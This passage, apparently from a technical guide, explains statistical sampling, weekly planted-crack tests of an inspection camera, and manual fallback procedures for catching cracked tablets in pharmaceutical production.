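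Cracks affect individual tablets, so the sample has to be much larger. A clean sample of 300 shows only that fewer than 1% of the accepted tablets are defective, which could still mean almost 4,000 in the batch. This upper limit falls to 0.1% after a week of clean samples and to 0.025% after four weeks, provided nothing about the line or the model has changed. If inspectors find one cracked tablet among the 300, the best estimate is that the batch contains more than 1,300, so the quality unit holds the batch and looks for the cause.

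The head of quality switches off the camera if it misses three of the 60 planted cracks. Inspectors then examine the tablets by eye on a slower line, as they have practised every month, and the quality unit rechecks every batch since the camera last passed the test. None of these batches has reached a patient, because the plant keeps each batch in its warehouse until the next weekly test. Operators stop relying on the soft sensor if the laboratory's measurement falls outside the agreed margin for two batches in a row. They go back to weighing tablets until the process engineer has found the reason.

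The random sample takes the most time. At five seconds per tablet, each inspector needs 25 minutes per batch, or more than eight hours a week for the two combined. A plant that can't spare the time could examine 100 tablets per batch, but finding no defects in a week would then show only that fewer than 0.3% are defective. It should still keep the weekly test with planted cracks, because that takes about an hour and would probably be the first check to show that the camera had started missing cracks.
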